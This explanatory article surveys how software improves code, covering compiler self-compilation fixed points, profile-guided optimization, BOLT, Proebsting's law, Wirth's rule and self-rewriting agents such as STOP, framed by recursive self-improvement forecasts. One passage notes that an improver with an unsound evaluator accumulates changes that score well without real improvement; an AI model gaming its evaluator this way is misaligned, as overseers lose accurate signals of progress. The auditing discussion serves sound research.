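# How far software has improved its own code: compilers, superoptimizers, genetic improvement and self-rewriting agents

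## What does it mean for software to improve its own code?

Programs that improve other programs have been in common use for decades. They make software run faster, use less memory or stop crashing, and almost every application on a phone or laptop has passed through at least one of them. Self-optimization is the narrower case in which the code a program changes includes its own, either directly or through a loop. Examples range from routine ones, such as a compiler that compiles itself, to recent experiments in which a language model rewrites the software that controls it. Forecasts about artificial intelligence rely heavily on this idea, because a system that got better at improving itself might keep doing so with little outside help. The existing cases provide evidence for checking those forecasts.

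### Code, compilers and optimization

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C or Rust that people can read and edit. A processor runs only machine code, a sequence of numbers encoding very small instructions, such as adding two values, copying a value from memory, or jumping to another instruction if a result is zero. A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine code.

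Any piece of source code can be translated correctly in many ways. Optimization means finding a version that gives the same output using less time, memory or energy. Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to N. Adding them one by one takes a million additions when N is a million. The formula N × (N + 1) / 2 gives the same total with one addition, one multiplication and one division, and some compilers make that substitution automatically. Optimization rarely finds the best possible version. Reducing the use of one resource also tends to increase the use of another. For example, a program that stores its results to avoid working them out again saves time but uses more memory.

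Most of the difficulty is in keeping the output the same. Many programs store a whole number in 32 bits, which can hold values up to about 2.1 billion. The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 50,000 is 1,250,025,000, which fits. But a careless version of the formula N × (N + 1) / 2 first multiplies 50,000 by 50,001, and the product, about 2.5 billion, does not fit. The program then returns a wrong answer where adding the numbers one by one gave the right one. A quick test with N at 10 would not reveal the error.

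### Propose, evaluate, keep or discard

The methods for improving code all follow the same basic loop. They propose a change, evaluate the result, keep or discard the change, and repeat. The improver is the program that proposes and selects the changes. The evaluator is whatever determines whether a change stays. It may be a test suite (a collection of inputs with known right answers), a timing run, a benchmark score or a mathematical proof.

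The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has published a minimal example of the loop, and *karpathy/autoresearch*, a guide to it, describes the steps. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run commands, edits the script that trains a small language model. The script runs for exactly five minutes, and the small model is then scored on how well it predicts text held back from its training. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise, it restores the old version. The agent can complete about twelve rounds an hour, or about a hundred overnight.

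Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, write the same step as an equation for agents that update themselves. Let A(t) be the version in use at round t and C the proposed replacement:

A(t + 1) = C if the evaluator accepts C, and A(t) otherwise.

The equation does not ensure that C is any good. A clumsy improver can still make slow progress if its evaluator is sound, but with an unsound evaluator even a clever improver accumulates changes that score well without improving the code.

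An ordinary compiler tests nothing while it runs because its developers have already evaluated the rewrites it uses. They satisfied themselves that each one preserves the meaning of a program and usually saves time, so the compiler applies the rewrites wherever they fit.

### Three degrees of self-reference

Software that improves code is self-improving only to the extent that it works on its own code, and usually it works on other programs. For example, a compiler takes the source code of a video player and produces a fast video player. The compiler itself doesn't change, so it optimizes the next application in the same way.

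But a compiler also has source code of its own, so its developers can use it to compile itself. Suppose they have written a new release with better optimization and built it with the old release. If they then use the new compiler to compile its own source code, they get a copy that produces the same translations faster. This is called self-application, and one pass is generally enough because further passes soon stop changing the compiler.

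Recursive self-improvement (RSI) asks for more. Here each improved version of the system carries out the next round of improvement. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built a small system along these lines. Their starting program, the seed improver, takes a piece of code and a scoring function, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns whichever scores highest. They then gave the seed improver its own source code to work on. Whatever it returned became the improver for the next round, which they write as

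I(t) = I(t − 1) applied to (û, I(t − 1), L),

where L is the language model and û is the score for an improver. The old improver appears twice on the right, once as the program doing the work and once as the text it works on. To calculate û, Zelikman and colleagues ran an improver on a set of ordinary programming problems and averaged the scores of its solutions.

Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge a gap in that way of scoring, since an improver that does better on ordinary problems is not necessarily better at rewriting itself. The language model, GPT-4 in their main experiments, also stays the same throughout. Only the harness changes, which is the code around the model that controls its prompts, tools, memory and search. For that reason, they do not call their system full recursive self-improvement (RSI).

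Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, also has three levels but sorts systems by what their changes achieve. The lowest is self-modification without improvement, as in computer viruses that rewrite themselves to escape detection. The next is improvement within a fixed method, and the highest is improvement in the system's ability to improve itself. On this account, designing a faster kind of memory would reach the highest level, but buying more memory would not. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" much more loosely, including cases where people still do almost all the work. The strict sense is more useful for studying the history of software, because the loose one would cover nearly everything programmers have done with computers to make better computers.

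Claims of self-improvement in the strict sense also need stronger evidence, because scores can rise for many rounds even if the improver never changes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, therefore separate claims about the product from claims about the process that made it. They describe a swap test for whether an improver has itself improved. The experimenter gives the earlier and later improvers the same starting program and the same budget, then compares their products on tasks that were not used in the selection. If the later improver's product is no better, the rising scores had another cause, perhaps more rounds or a better starting point each time.

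### How much each gain buys

Even if an improver passes the swap test, its gains may shrink until the loop stops. I. J. Good, a mathematician, argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked what would have to be true for that to happen, and borrowed a number, k, from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons produced by the fissions that one neutron causes. For software, the reinvestment factor k is how much further improvement one unit of improvement makes possible.

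Suppose each round of improvement produces k times the gain of the round before. If k is 0.5, a gain of 10 units leads to 5 more, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the total never passes 20. If k is 0.9, the total never passes 100. If k is exactly 1, every round adds the same amount, and as long as k stays above 1, each round adds more than the one before.

A gain counts towards k only if it goes back into the work of improving. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* describes a friend who never saves. When urged to invest, the friend buys a $10,000 bond but plans to spend the $500 it pays each year. The friend is better off, but the gains don't compound. Similarly, a faster video player is useful, but it doesn't improve the compiler that produced it.

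k measures growth per round, regardless of how long a round takes. The first human-made critical reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because a small share of the neutrons arrived late, from the breakdown of fission products. Yudkowsky points out that the level would have doubled every tenth of a second if prompt neutrons alone had given the same k. A software loop with k comfortably above 1 would still improve slowly if each round took a year.

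The value of k also need not stay constant, and diminishing returns are a good reason to expect it to fall. Returns diminish when each further unit of search, money or time brings less gain than the last, usually because the improver finds the easy changes first. For example, a search might find a 1% speedup among its first hundred candidates, another among the next thousand, and a third among the ten thousand after that. A fourth may well exist, but finding it will take many more candidates.

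A ceiling, unlike diminishing returns, is a limit that no budget can overcome. If a program must read a ten-gigabyte file from a disk that delivers one gigabyte a second, no rewriting will bring it under ten seconds. On a chart, both kinds of limit can look like a curve that climbs and then flattens. The difference shows only with a much larger budget, since a thousandfold increase still brings some improvement under diminishing returns but none at a ceiling. The early part of a curve is an even poorer guide, because exponential growth often describes the start of a process that later levels off, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes.

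Some limits on a program's speed come from its method rather than its task. A program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time needs about N additions, however well a compiler arranges them. The formula N(N+1)/2 gives the same sum in three operations, however large N is. So when a program seems impossible to speed up, often only its current method has reached its limit, and an improver restricted to small edits may never find another.

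### Amdahl's law

A more common ceiling comes from improving only part of a program. Let p be the share of the running time that the part takes, and s the factor by which it gets faster. Then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

If a program runs for 100 seconds and spends 5 of them in one part, p is 0.05. Doubling the speed of that part (s = 2) cuts its time to 2.5 seconds and the whole run to 97.5, making the program about 2.6% faster (100 / 97.5 ≈ 1.026). Doubling the part's speed again saves only 1.25 seconds, a further gain of 1.3%, and the next doubling brings less than 0.7%. Even if the part took no time at all, the run would still last 95 seconds, and the program would be only 5.3% faster than at the start. Each doubling therefore brings a smaller gain than the last, and the total gain has a limit that can be calculated in advance from p.

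The rule is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, although his original paper contains no equations. Amdahl (1967) argued against the view that the future lay in machines with many processors. About 40% of the instructions in production work went to "data management housekeeping", which apparently had to run sequentially. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might cut that share by half, but probably not by two-thirds. The housekeeping alone would then limit the machine to five to seven times the sequential rate, no matter how many processors shared the rest of the work.

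The same arithmetic applies to the improvement loop. In Karpathy's set-up, each test takes five minutes. If the agent needs thirty seconds to write an edit, a round lasts five and a half minutes, and writing edits instantly would raise the pace only from about eleven rounds an hour to twelve. But Amdahl's law limits only the number of rounds, so an agent with better ideas could still get far more out of the same twelve tests.

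## Does a compiler that compiles itself keep getting faster?

A compiler that compiles itself usually gets faster only once. Compiling the source again with the faster copy produces the same program, bit for bit. Compiler developers rely on this enough to treat any difference as a sign of a bug.

### Three stages and a fixed point

A compiler written in its own language needs some existing compiler to translate it the first time, usually an earlier version of itself. Programmers call this bootstrapping. GCC, the free compiler from the GNU project, does it in three stages by default. Let S be the source code of the new version, and write C(S) for the machine code that a compiler C produces from S. Then

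stage 1 = old compiler(S)

stage 2 = stage 1(S)

stage 3 = stage 2(S).

Stage 1 already contains the new version's optimizations, but the old compiler generated its machine code, so it may apply them slowly. Its speed matters little at this point. According to GCC's installation manual, the default settings leave stage 1 unoptimized when the old compiler is also GCC. Apple does much the same with Clang, the other main free compiler for C and C++. *Advanced Build Configurations*, a guide from LLVM, the project that develops Clang, describes Apple's stage 1 as a throwaway.

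Stage 2 is the first copy of the compiler to be compiled with the new optimizations, so any gain from self-compilation appears here. The compiler can get smaller as well as faster. Paul W. (2024) quotes Douglas McIlroy's recollection that when Dennis Ritchie added an optimization to the original C compiler, its source code grew but its compiled code might even shrink.

Stage 3 should be identical to stage 2. Stages 1 and 2 consist of different instructions because different compilers produced them, but both are translations of S. If both translations are correct, the two programs give the same output for the same input. Stage 1 produces stage 2 when it compiles S, and stage 2 produces stage 3 when it compiles S, so stages 2 and 3 must be identical. The process has then reached a fixed point, and a fourth stage would be the same as the third.

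A mismatch therefore points to a fault somewhere in the chain. The GCC manual calls a mismatch a potentially serious bug, and says it normally means that stage 2 has compiled GCC incorrectly. LLVM's developers use the same comparison to catch non-determinism, where a compiler's output for the same input varies between runs. A match doesn't rule out a bug. If a bug affects only floating-point arithmetic, and the compiler's own source contains almost none, all three stages can have the bug while stages 2 and 3 still match.

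The fixed point follows from the rule that a compiler must preserve what a program does. What a compiler does is produce translations. Optimizing it may change how quickly a translation appears but never the translation itself, so the faster compiler is no better than the slow one at making programs fast. In terms of the reinvestment factor, k is zero. (An AI system that rewrites itself is under no such rule, since the aim is usually to change its output.)

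### A compiler that runs out of time

Yudkowsky described an exception in 2008. Suppose a compiler has too many possible optimizations to search them all, so it stops after a fixed time, such as an hour, and uses whatever it has found. A faster copy of this compiler would find more optimizations in the same hour, so its output would improve and stage 3 would no longer equal stage 2.

Say that an hour's search at the original speed makes a program 20% faster, and that the gain grows in proportion to the amount of searching. Each round starts again from the same source code. If v(n) is the compiler's speed after n rounds, and v(0) is 1, then

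v(n + 1) = 1 + 0.2 × v(n).

The first round gives 1.2. In the second, the compiler gets through 1.2 times as much searching in its hour, which gives 1 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.24. The third round gives 1.248 and the fourth 1.2496. In general

v(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ,

with k = 0.2 here, and for any k from 0 up to but not including 1 the sum approaches 1 / (1 − k), in this case 1.25. Four-fifths of the total gain arrives in the first round.

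At k = 1, the speed would go 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on without limit, and at k = 1.5 it would go 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125. But even for k = 1, one hour of search would have to double a program's speed, two hours triple it and three hours quadruple it. This would have to continue however fast the program had already become.

Even at k = 0.2 the example is generous, and Yudkowsky called the proportional gain unrealistic. With diminishing returns, the compiler might need four times as much searching to double the gain, so that

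v(n + 1) = 1 + 0.2 × √v(n).

The speed then settles at about 1.221 times the original, and all the rounds after the first together add two percentage points instead of five. Under the same square-root rule, even a compiler that doubled its speed in the first round would level off at about 2.62 times its original speed.

The example also holds only if the extra optimizations suit the compiler's own code, there are always more to find, and the compiler keeps looking for them until a time limit. Ordinary compilers run through a fixed list of optimizations and then stop. When they do cut a search short, they generally limit the number of steps rather than the time, because a time limit would make the output depend on how busy the machine was. A faster version of such a compiler therefore does the same optimizations in less time.

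### What a record of use adds

Developers have made compilers a good deal faster by recompiling them, but very little of the gain comes from the compiler compiling itself. In *Building the toolchain with PGO*, mstorsjo (2025) built Clang 20.1.6 in several ways and timed how long each build took to compile the database engine SQLite. The test was part of the work on llvm-mingw, a package of compilers and related tools for producing Windows programs.

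| How mstorsjo built Clang 20.1.6 | Speedup when compiling SQLite |
|---|---|
| With GCC 13 | baseline |
| With Clang 18 | 1% |
| With Clang 18 and link-time optimization | 10% |
| With Clang 18 and a profile | 36% |
| With Clang 18, a profile and link-time optimization | 49% |

A 49% speedup means the job takes about a third less time. Because Clang 18 did the building, none of these copies is strictly Clang 20 compiled by itself. The 1% is how much better Clang 18 optimizes this source code than GCC 13 does. In a similar test with older compilers, the copy built with Clang 14 was slightly slower than the one built with GCC 11. Building with Clang 20 would have been a purer test of self-compilation, but one more year of work on Clang's optimizations is unlikely to add much compared with the 36%.

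The 36% comes from profile-guided optimization (PGO). The developer first builds a copy of the compiler with counters that record how often it takes each path through its code, and uses it to compile sample programs. The developer then builds the compiler again using these counts. Source code alone doesn't show whether a condition holds nearly always or once in a million times. With the counts, the compiler doing the build can lay out the common path as one unbroken run of instructions and move rarely used code, such as error handling, elsewhere.

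Compilers normally translate each source file separately. Link-time optimization (LTO) postpones part of that work until the files are combined into one program, which allows optimizations across files. LTO made Clang about 10% faster without a profile and added about 9% when a profile was already in use, so the gains from the two techniques hardly overlap, and the profile accounts for most of the 49%.

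Other timings of Clang are similar. In the LLVM developer discussion *Use thinlto and pgo for x86_64 windows release packaging* (2023), one developer reports that PGO cut the time to build Clang on Windows from 4 minutes 55 seconds to 3 minutes 49, a speedup of 29%. Adding ThinLTO, a form of LTO that takes less compute, raised the speedup to 35%. Grossman (2025), in *Update Clang on Windows*, quotes a report from everyday use that a set of tests took about an hour with the first release of llvm-mingw to use PGO, down from about 80 minutes.

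Some compilers gain less. GCC's manual mentions a speedup of about 7% on C programs, from experiments with the old version 3.3, and The Go Blog reports 2–4% for version 1.21 of the Go compiler.

None of these gains compounds. PGO, like any optimization, has to preserve behaviour, so a compiler built with a profile runs faster but produces the same code as one built without. Recording a second profile wouldn't help much. The counters record which paths the compiler takes, regardless of how quickly it takes them, so the same sample programs would give the same counts. PGO adds information from outside the compiler about how it is used, and one good set of runs supplies most of it.

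### A second use of the same information

Developers can get somewhat more out of such runs by profiling the finished machine code. BOLT, a tool from Facebook, rearranges a program after the compiler has finished. Panchenko, Auler and colleagues (2018) explain why a profile is more accurate at that stage. Suppose a small function first checks whether a number is positive. Two other functions call it, one always with positive numbers and the other always with negative ones. To save time, the compiler copies the small function into both callers. If they run equally often, a profile tied to the source code shows a 50–50 split at the check, so the compiler can't tell which path to put first in either copy. A profile of the finished machine code counts each copy separately.

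BOLT made a Clang already optimized with PGO and LTO 15.0% faster at a full build of Clang, and a GCC already optimized with PGO 7.45% faster. The improved Clang executed only 0.7% fewer instructions, but it took 44.3% fewer branches, which are jumps away from the next instruction in memory. Processors run faster through instructions that are next to each other, partly because more of the needed instructions fit in the cache, a small and very fast memory.

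Timings in LLVM's BOLT tutorial, *Optimizing Clang*, show that much of BOLT's benefit overlaps with that of PGO and LTO. On a 48-core machine, an ordinary Clang took 253.32 seconds to build Clang. A copy optimized with PGO and LTO took 202.72 seconds, and adding BOLT reduced that to 180.11, a saving of about 23 seconds. When applied to the ordinary Clang, BOLT saved more than 50 seconds.

Build times grow as the gains shrink. The script in LLVM's guide to PGO that automates the process builds Clang four times from scratch. In the Windows tests, PGO increased the time needed to produce a release from 90 minutes to 100. Adding ThinLTO increased it to 3 hours 44 minutes and made the compiler about 5% faster than with PGO alone. The developer who ran the tests was tempted to leave ThinLTO out.

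### When the profile doesn't fit

A profile describes how a compiler behaved on particular programs with particular settings. The same LLVM guide warns that even a very accurate profile of a compiler generating x86 code is little help to someone generating ARM code.

The BOLT tutorial tested this by compiling a program outside the profile. The profile came from Clang compiling Clang, a task that BOLT sped up by more than 12%. The time to compile MySQL's database server fell from 136.06 to 126.10 seconds, a speedup of 8%. Adding a profile of the MySQL build reduced the time to 124.74 seconds without slowing the original task, so limited coverage accounted for part of the difference. Another part probably arose because the compiler had slightly fewer cache misses on MySQL before BOLT was applied.

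A poorly matched profile can make a compiler slower. Yakubova and Meijer (2025) reported in *BOLT'ed Clang*, a talk at the European LLVM meeting, that Clang 20 with LTO, PGO and BOLT ran 27% faster than a standard build on 64-bit ARM processors. In versions up to Clang 19, the optimized compiler had been 4% slower on SQLite and also slower on several other C programs. Yakubova and Meijer suspected that the training programs, which were modern C++ code from LLVM, were the cause. Adding C programs to the profile fixed the problem in Clang 19, but they were the same programs used for testing, so the result doesn't show how the new profile would do on unfamiliar C code. In Clang 20, which had a broader training set as standard, the optimized compiler was 20% faster on SQLite, and the extra C profiles added less than 2%.

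That caution also applies to mstorsjo's figures. The programs used to train the released llvm-mingw packages include SQLite, which is also the program in the benchmark. If the benchmarked copies were trained on the same programs, 36% is close to a best case.

A profile can also become less useful when the program stays the same but the system changes. The forum post *PGO for cross compilation* also describes tests in which mstorsjo recorded a profile on Linux and used it to build Clang for Windows. Clang can place its profiling counters either by the structure of the source code or in the compiler's internal version of the program. On Linux, the internal counters gave a speedup of 36%, against 30% for the source-level counters. For Windows, the internal counters gave only 15%, while the source-level counters still gave 25% (over a slightly faster baseline), probably because the internal version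 differs more between systems. The compiler ignores the recorded counts for any function that no longer matches them.

### Wirth's rule

Bootstrapping and profiling leave the compiler's source code unchanged. To move the fixed point, somebody has to change the source. LLVM's developers do this all the time. The abstract of the talk *Faster Compilation* (2025) reports that over two release cycles they made the back-end, which generates machine code, up to 18% faster in its unoptimized mode. But many changes, such as adding a new optimization, make the compiled programs faster but slow the compiler down by giving it more work.

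Niklaus Wirth, the designer of the languages Pascal, Modula-2 and Oberon, weighed an optimization's benefit against its added compile time by timing the compiler compiling itself. The practice is well documented, mainly by people who worked with him. Franz, who joined Wirth's group in early 1989, writes in *Oberon* that Wirth accepted an optimization only if it sped up the compiler enough to make up for the time it added. Franz didn't know whether Wirth had invented the measure. *Re: algorithm performance*, a post to the comp.compilers newsgroup, is an outsider's recollection of a 1992 keynote address in which Wirth used the measure to compare Oberon's compiler, which compiled itself in about 6 seconds, with a C++ compiler that needed about 20 minutes. Both times are from memory.

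Suppose a compiler takes 10 seconds to compile itself, and a new optimization adds half a second of work. The developer has to compile it twice before timing it, because the first pass produces a compiler that contains the optimization but hasn't yet benefited from it. At the old speed, the finished compiler would take 10.5 seconds to compile itself. Unless the optimization makes its code at least 5% faster, self-compilation takes longer than before, and the developer removes the optimization. People still propose the changes, but this is an early example of testing a change by running a program on itself. The test works because any improvement in the code that such a compiler generates also speeds up the compiler, as Mössenböck points out in *Compiler Construction*.

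Wirth applied the rule to existing code as well. His compiler kept the names in a program in a sorted tree, which allows fast lookup among many entries. He replaced the tree with a plain list, and the new compiler was smaller and faster. The change horrified his doctoral students, who thought the tree elegant and knew the work that had gone into it. Mössenböck explains that measurements showed a procedure usually contains no more than ten names, and a list is good enough for so few.

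The developers of Chez Scheme, a compiler for the language Scheme, adopted the same rule in the mid-1980s to keep compilation fast, because people used the compiler interactively. According to Dybvig's *The Development of Chez Scheme*, their early optimizations saved more compile time than they added, but the developers later rejected several others under the rule, including a first attempt at an optimizer that worked on the source code.

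Self-compilation time is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it reflects performance on only one program. Hague (2012), in *A Forgotten Principle of Compiler Design*, notes that the Oberon compiler does little floating-point arithmetic, so an optimization for floating-point code could fail the test even if it helped other programs a great deal. Franz concedes that on the newer processors of the time, Wirth-style compilers couldn't quite match their competitors' code, mainly because they used a simpler method of deciding which values to keep in registers. The rule also counts a second of compiling as equal to a second of running. That suits a programmer who recompiles all day, but someone who compiles a weather model once and runs it for a month would gladly wait another hour for faster code.

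## How much have decades of compiler research speeded up ordinary programs?

On the same hardware, each year of compiler development has made ordinary programs somewhere between 0 and 4% faster. Even that wide range comes from only a handful of tests, several of them small.

The best-known figure is at the top of the range. In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher, proposed that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. This was a play on Moore's law, which in its popular form holds that hardware doubles in speed every 18 months. A speed that doubles every D years grows each year by

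2^(1/D) − 1,

which is about 4% for 18 years and 59% for 18 months. Over 18 years, better compilers would make a program twice as fast, while better hardware would make it 4,096 times as fast.

### Optimized against unoptimized code

Proebsting reasoned that an optimizer's contribution is the ratio between the speeds of benchmark programs compiled with optimization on and with it off. If that ratio is about 4, and people have worked on optimization for about 36 years, then speed has doubled every 18 years. Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, explains that Proebsting chose the 4 and the 36 so that the doubling time in years would match Moore's 18 months. *Yannis's Law*, a similar rule about programmer productivity, describes Proebsting's law as meant to provoke rather than predict. Proebsting wanted researchers to spend less effort on optimization and more on making programmers productive.

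Scott ran the experiment on a workstation with a 600 MHz Alpha processor, using test programs from SPEC95, a standard set for comparing computers. For the optimized speeds, Scott took the manufacturer's best published results for a nearly identical machine, assuming that a manufacturer would choose the fastest settings. For the unoptimized speeds, Scott compiled the programs with optimization off and averaged three runs.

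Optimization made the integer programs, which included a compiler and a file compressor, 3.3 times as fast on average, with individual ratios from 2.4 to 5.0. The nine floating-point programs, which do mainly scientific calculations, became 8.1 times as fast on average. Two of them had ratios of about 17, which raised the average above the median of 5.9. Scott dates the start of the research to 1955, and counting from then, the averages equal gains of a little under 3% a year for integer programs and a little under 5% for floating-point ones. Counting from the mid-1960s instead raises the integer figure to 3.6%. Scott concluded that the law was probably true, though slightly optimistic for ordinary programs.

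The ratio's weakness is its unoptimized baseline. Scott acknowledged that even with optimization off, the manufacturer's C compiler tidied up short runs of instructions and compared the efficiency of alternatives when choosing instructions. The baseline therefore already benefited from some compiler research. For the floating-point programs, the baseline used a different compiler, GNU Fortran, so part of the 8.1 ratio may come from differences between the two compilers.

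In *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, Lopes and Regehr (2018) reject the ratio as a test of the law because "unoptimized" has no objective meaning. A recent measurement supports their objection. In *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems*, da Silva, Leite and Pereira (2025) found a ratio of 2.44 using Clang 20.1 on 28 programs from SPEC's 2017 set. That is lower than both of Scott's averages, which would mean optimizers had got worse since 2001 if the ratio measured progress.

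### Old and new compilers on one machine

A better test compiles the same source code with old and new compilers and runs the results on the same machine. Lopes and Regehr note that this is easy over a few years but hard over decades, because every compiler in the test has to support the same computer and programs. They expected such a test to show a speedup of less than 4% a year.

The most recent study covers nine years of GCC. Da Silva and colleagues compiled a program with six versions, from GCC 5 to GCC 14, at several optimization levels. (-O0 turns off nearly all optimization, -O2 is the usual choice for released software, and -O3 applies more optimizations.) At -O3 the program's running time fell by about 27%, which makes it 37% faster, or 3.6% a year. That is close to Proebsting's figure, but it comes from a single artificial program, which a tool generated from a small set of rules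 for nesting loops, branches and function calls.

Kapoulkine (2022), in a blog post also called *On Proebsting's Law*, compared LLVM 2.7, from 2010, with LLVM 11, from 2020, using his own library of about 8,500 lines for processing 3D models. Proebsting's law predicts a speedup of about 50% over those ten and a half years, but most of the library's algorithms became only 10–20% faster. Of the twelve that Kapoulkine timed at -O2, the most improved took 26% less time and two took 4–5% more. Kapoulkine suggested changing the law's 18 years to 50. He described the comparison as an evening's fun and noted that the library was already carefully hand-tuned, which may have left the compiler less to improve.

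Two other comparisons used larger sets of programs. *Changes in optimization performance of gcc over time* analyses Vladimir Makarow's timings of nine roughly annual GCC releases from 2003 to 2010. Each release made SPEC's integer programs from 2000 run about 0.6% faster in 32-bit code and 1.4% faster in 64-bit code. Larabel (2021), in *GCC 8 Through GCC 11 Stable Plus GCC 12 Compiler Benchmarks*, ran 140 tests for the hardware site Phoronix on versions of GCC from 8.5 to an early version of 12. Average performance barely changed. GCC 11 made a finance library noticeably faster and a cryptography library slower, but the cryptography library regained its speed in GCC 12.

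| Comparison | Gain per year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Proebsting's law | 3.9% | 18 |
| GCC 5 to 14, one artificial program | 3.6% | 20 |
| LLVM 2.7 to 11, 3D library | 0.9–1.8% | 40–76 |
| GCC 3.2 to 4.5, SPEC integer programs | 0.6–1.4% | 50–116 |
| GCC 8 to 12, 140 tests | close to 0 | – |

For ordinary programs at ordinary settings, a speedup of 1% a year is a safer guess than 4%, because the lowest measured rate comes from the broadest test and the highest from the narrowest.

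Chip makers report more for the newest release. Christina's *GCC 15*, a post for the chip designer Arm, reports gains of 3–5% on SPEC's 2017 programs. Intel (2025) reports a gain of 11.34% over GCC 14 on the floating-point programs at -O2. Most of Intel's gain came from vectorization, in which one instruction processes several numbers at once. GCC 12 had introduced it at -O2 only for loops whose number of repetitions was fixed in advance and divided evenly into vectors, because developers worried about code size. GCC 15 relaxed that condition. Anyone who already compiled at -O3, where GCC vectorizes more freely, probably gained less.

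### The cost in compile time

Newer compilers take longer to produce this faster code. In the nine-year GCC test, compile time rose by about 42%, and by 31% even at -O0. Compile time for Kapoulkine's library at -O2 more than doubled, from 0.618 seconds with LLVM 2.7 to 1.350 seconds with LLVM 11. With optimization off, it rose by only 13%, so nearly all the extra time went into optimizing.

That tradeoff fails Wirth's rule, because a compiler that does twice the work can't make up the time by running 10–20% faster. Most users accept the longer wait because they compile a program far less often than they run it, and because new computers have offset much of the delay.

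Programmers will wait only so long for a compiler to finish, though, which limits how much it can optimize. Lopes and Regehr describe a compiler as facing a set of intractable search problems with very little time to solve them. The order of optimizations also matters, because one can enable or block another. No compiler has time to try every order, so compiler developers choose one that usually works well.

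### What the tests leave out

An average can hide large differences between programs. Liu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *The Unseen Delta*, compiled 54 programs at -O3 with GCC 15.1 and Clang 20.1, both released in 2025. The two versions differed in speed by more than 5% for 27 programs, and by more than 10% for 16 of those. Clang's version was faster for 14 of the 27 and GCC's for 13. The largest difference was in a simulation of heat diffusion, where GCC's version used 80.8% fewer processor cycles, making it about five times as fast. The two compilers might look equal on average even though each misses speedups that the other finds, so a flat average is poor evidence that compilers can't improve further.

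Tests on one fixed machine also leave out the benefits of compiler support for newer processors. The nine-year GCC test used a processor older than GCC 5, so it could not measure any gains from instructions that later chips introduced. The Linux company SUSE's guide to GCC 14 describes an older GCC that, without this support, mistakes a recent AMD server processor for a much earlier model. It then produces 128-bit vector instructions for a chip that can efficiently handle 512-bit ones.

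Settings such as -O2 also leave out some of the strongest techniques. SUSE's *Advanced Optimization and New Capabilities of GCC 15* reports that combining link-time optimization with profile-guided optimization made SPEC's 2017 integer programs 15.6% faster than -O2 alone. Ten years of LLVM releases sped up Kapoulkine's library by about the same amount.

Processors now do part of the compiler's job by reordering instructions as they run and executing several at once, so a compiler gains less by arranging them well. Liu and colleagues describe two versions of a loop, with six and five instructions, that run equally fast because the processor can start a new repetition every cycle in both. In a linear-algebra benchmark, GCC's version executed 16.8% more instructions than Clang's but took 13.3% fewer cycles. Proebsting's comparison counts optimizations that move into the chip as progress in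 hardware.

Tests that recompile old C programs can't detect how optimization changes the way people write programs, which may be their largest omission. Scott cites a reply to Proebsting by Bill Pugh, another compiler researcher, who argued that optimization research is worthwhile when it lets programmers use convenient, high-level features without losing much speed. Such features generate a lot of redundant work, which the optimizer removes. Da Silva and colleagues happened to measure an example in V, a young programming language with two compilers. One translates V directly into machine code with very little optimization, and the test program took about 3,200 seconds. The other translates V into C and passes it to Clang, and the same program took 270 seconds. Reusing an existing optimizer therefore made the program nearly twelve times as fast.

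### Do optimizing compilers still matter?

The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein went further than Proebsting in a 2015 talk, "The death of optimizing compilers". He argued that almost all code is either hot, meaning that the program spends much of its time there, or cold. In his view, hot code is worth optimizing by hand, which experts do better than compilers, while cold code takes so little time that, by Amdahl's law, speeding it up barely changes the total running time. He also argued that as computers process more data, the hot part becomes a smaller share of the code, leaving compilers with less and less that matters.

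Some evidence supports Bernstein. In the Phoronix tests, the GCC version made little difference to video encoders and other programs that rely on hand-written machine instructions. A commenter on *Compiler Optimizations are Awesome*, Regehr's reply to Bernstein, describes an example program from a 1982 book on efficient programming. Rewriting its source code with the book's techniques made it 2.7 times as fast, even with GCC 5.2 optimizing at -O3. Rewriting it in assembly language, a readable form of machine code, then doubled that speed.

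Regehr agrees that people should tune hot loops by hand when the compiler's output is too slow. But people who can do this well are scarce and expensive, and hand-tuned code costs more to maintain. If a compiler makes code 50% faster, far less of it needs hand-tuning. Optimization also shrinks code that rarely runs, which matters on devices with little storage.

Bernstein's division into hot and cold doesn't fit all software either. Another commenter, from the team that profiles programs across Google's data centres, reports that running time there is spread thinly over many functions. There is no single hot loop to rewrite, so a compiler that speeds up everything by 1% is useful. Someone else in the discussion objected that mature software looks like this because programmers have already fixed its hot spots. That seems plausible, but after those fixes the compiler is still a practical way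 to make the rest faster.

### A return on human work

People found and programmed nearly all of these optimizations. Regehr guesses that a few thousand people actively work on compiler optimization, and almost everyone who uses a computer benefits. Even a 1% speedup a year may be an excellent result for so few people, but because it comes from their work, we can infer little from it about what a compiler could achieve by improving itself.

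Better optimizers could speed up compiler research by making the compiler itself faster, but the work they added outweighed that benefit, and compile times rose. Without faster computers, developers who test a change by rebuilding and running a compiler would have waited longer for each result.

A low yearly rate of speedup does not prove that good optimizations are running out. Lopes and Regehr point out that compiler teams also have to fix bugs, support new languages and processors, and respond to security flaws in hardware. We would need to know how much work went into optimization each year to tell diminishing returns from a lack of effort. Lopes and Regehr could name only one paper, from 2001, on the economics of compiler optimization.

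## What have superoptimizers found, and why do they stop at short pieces of code?

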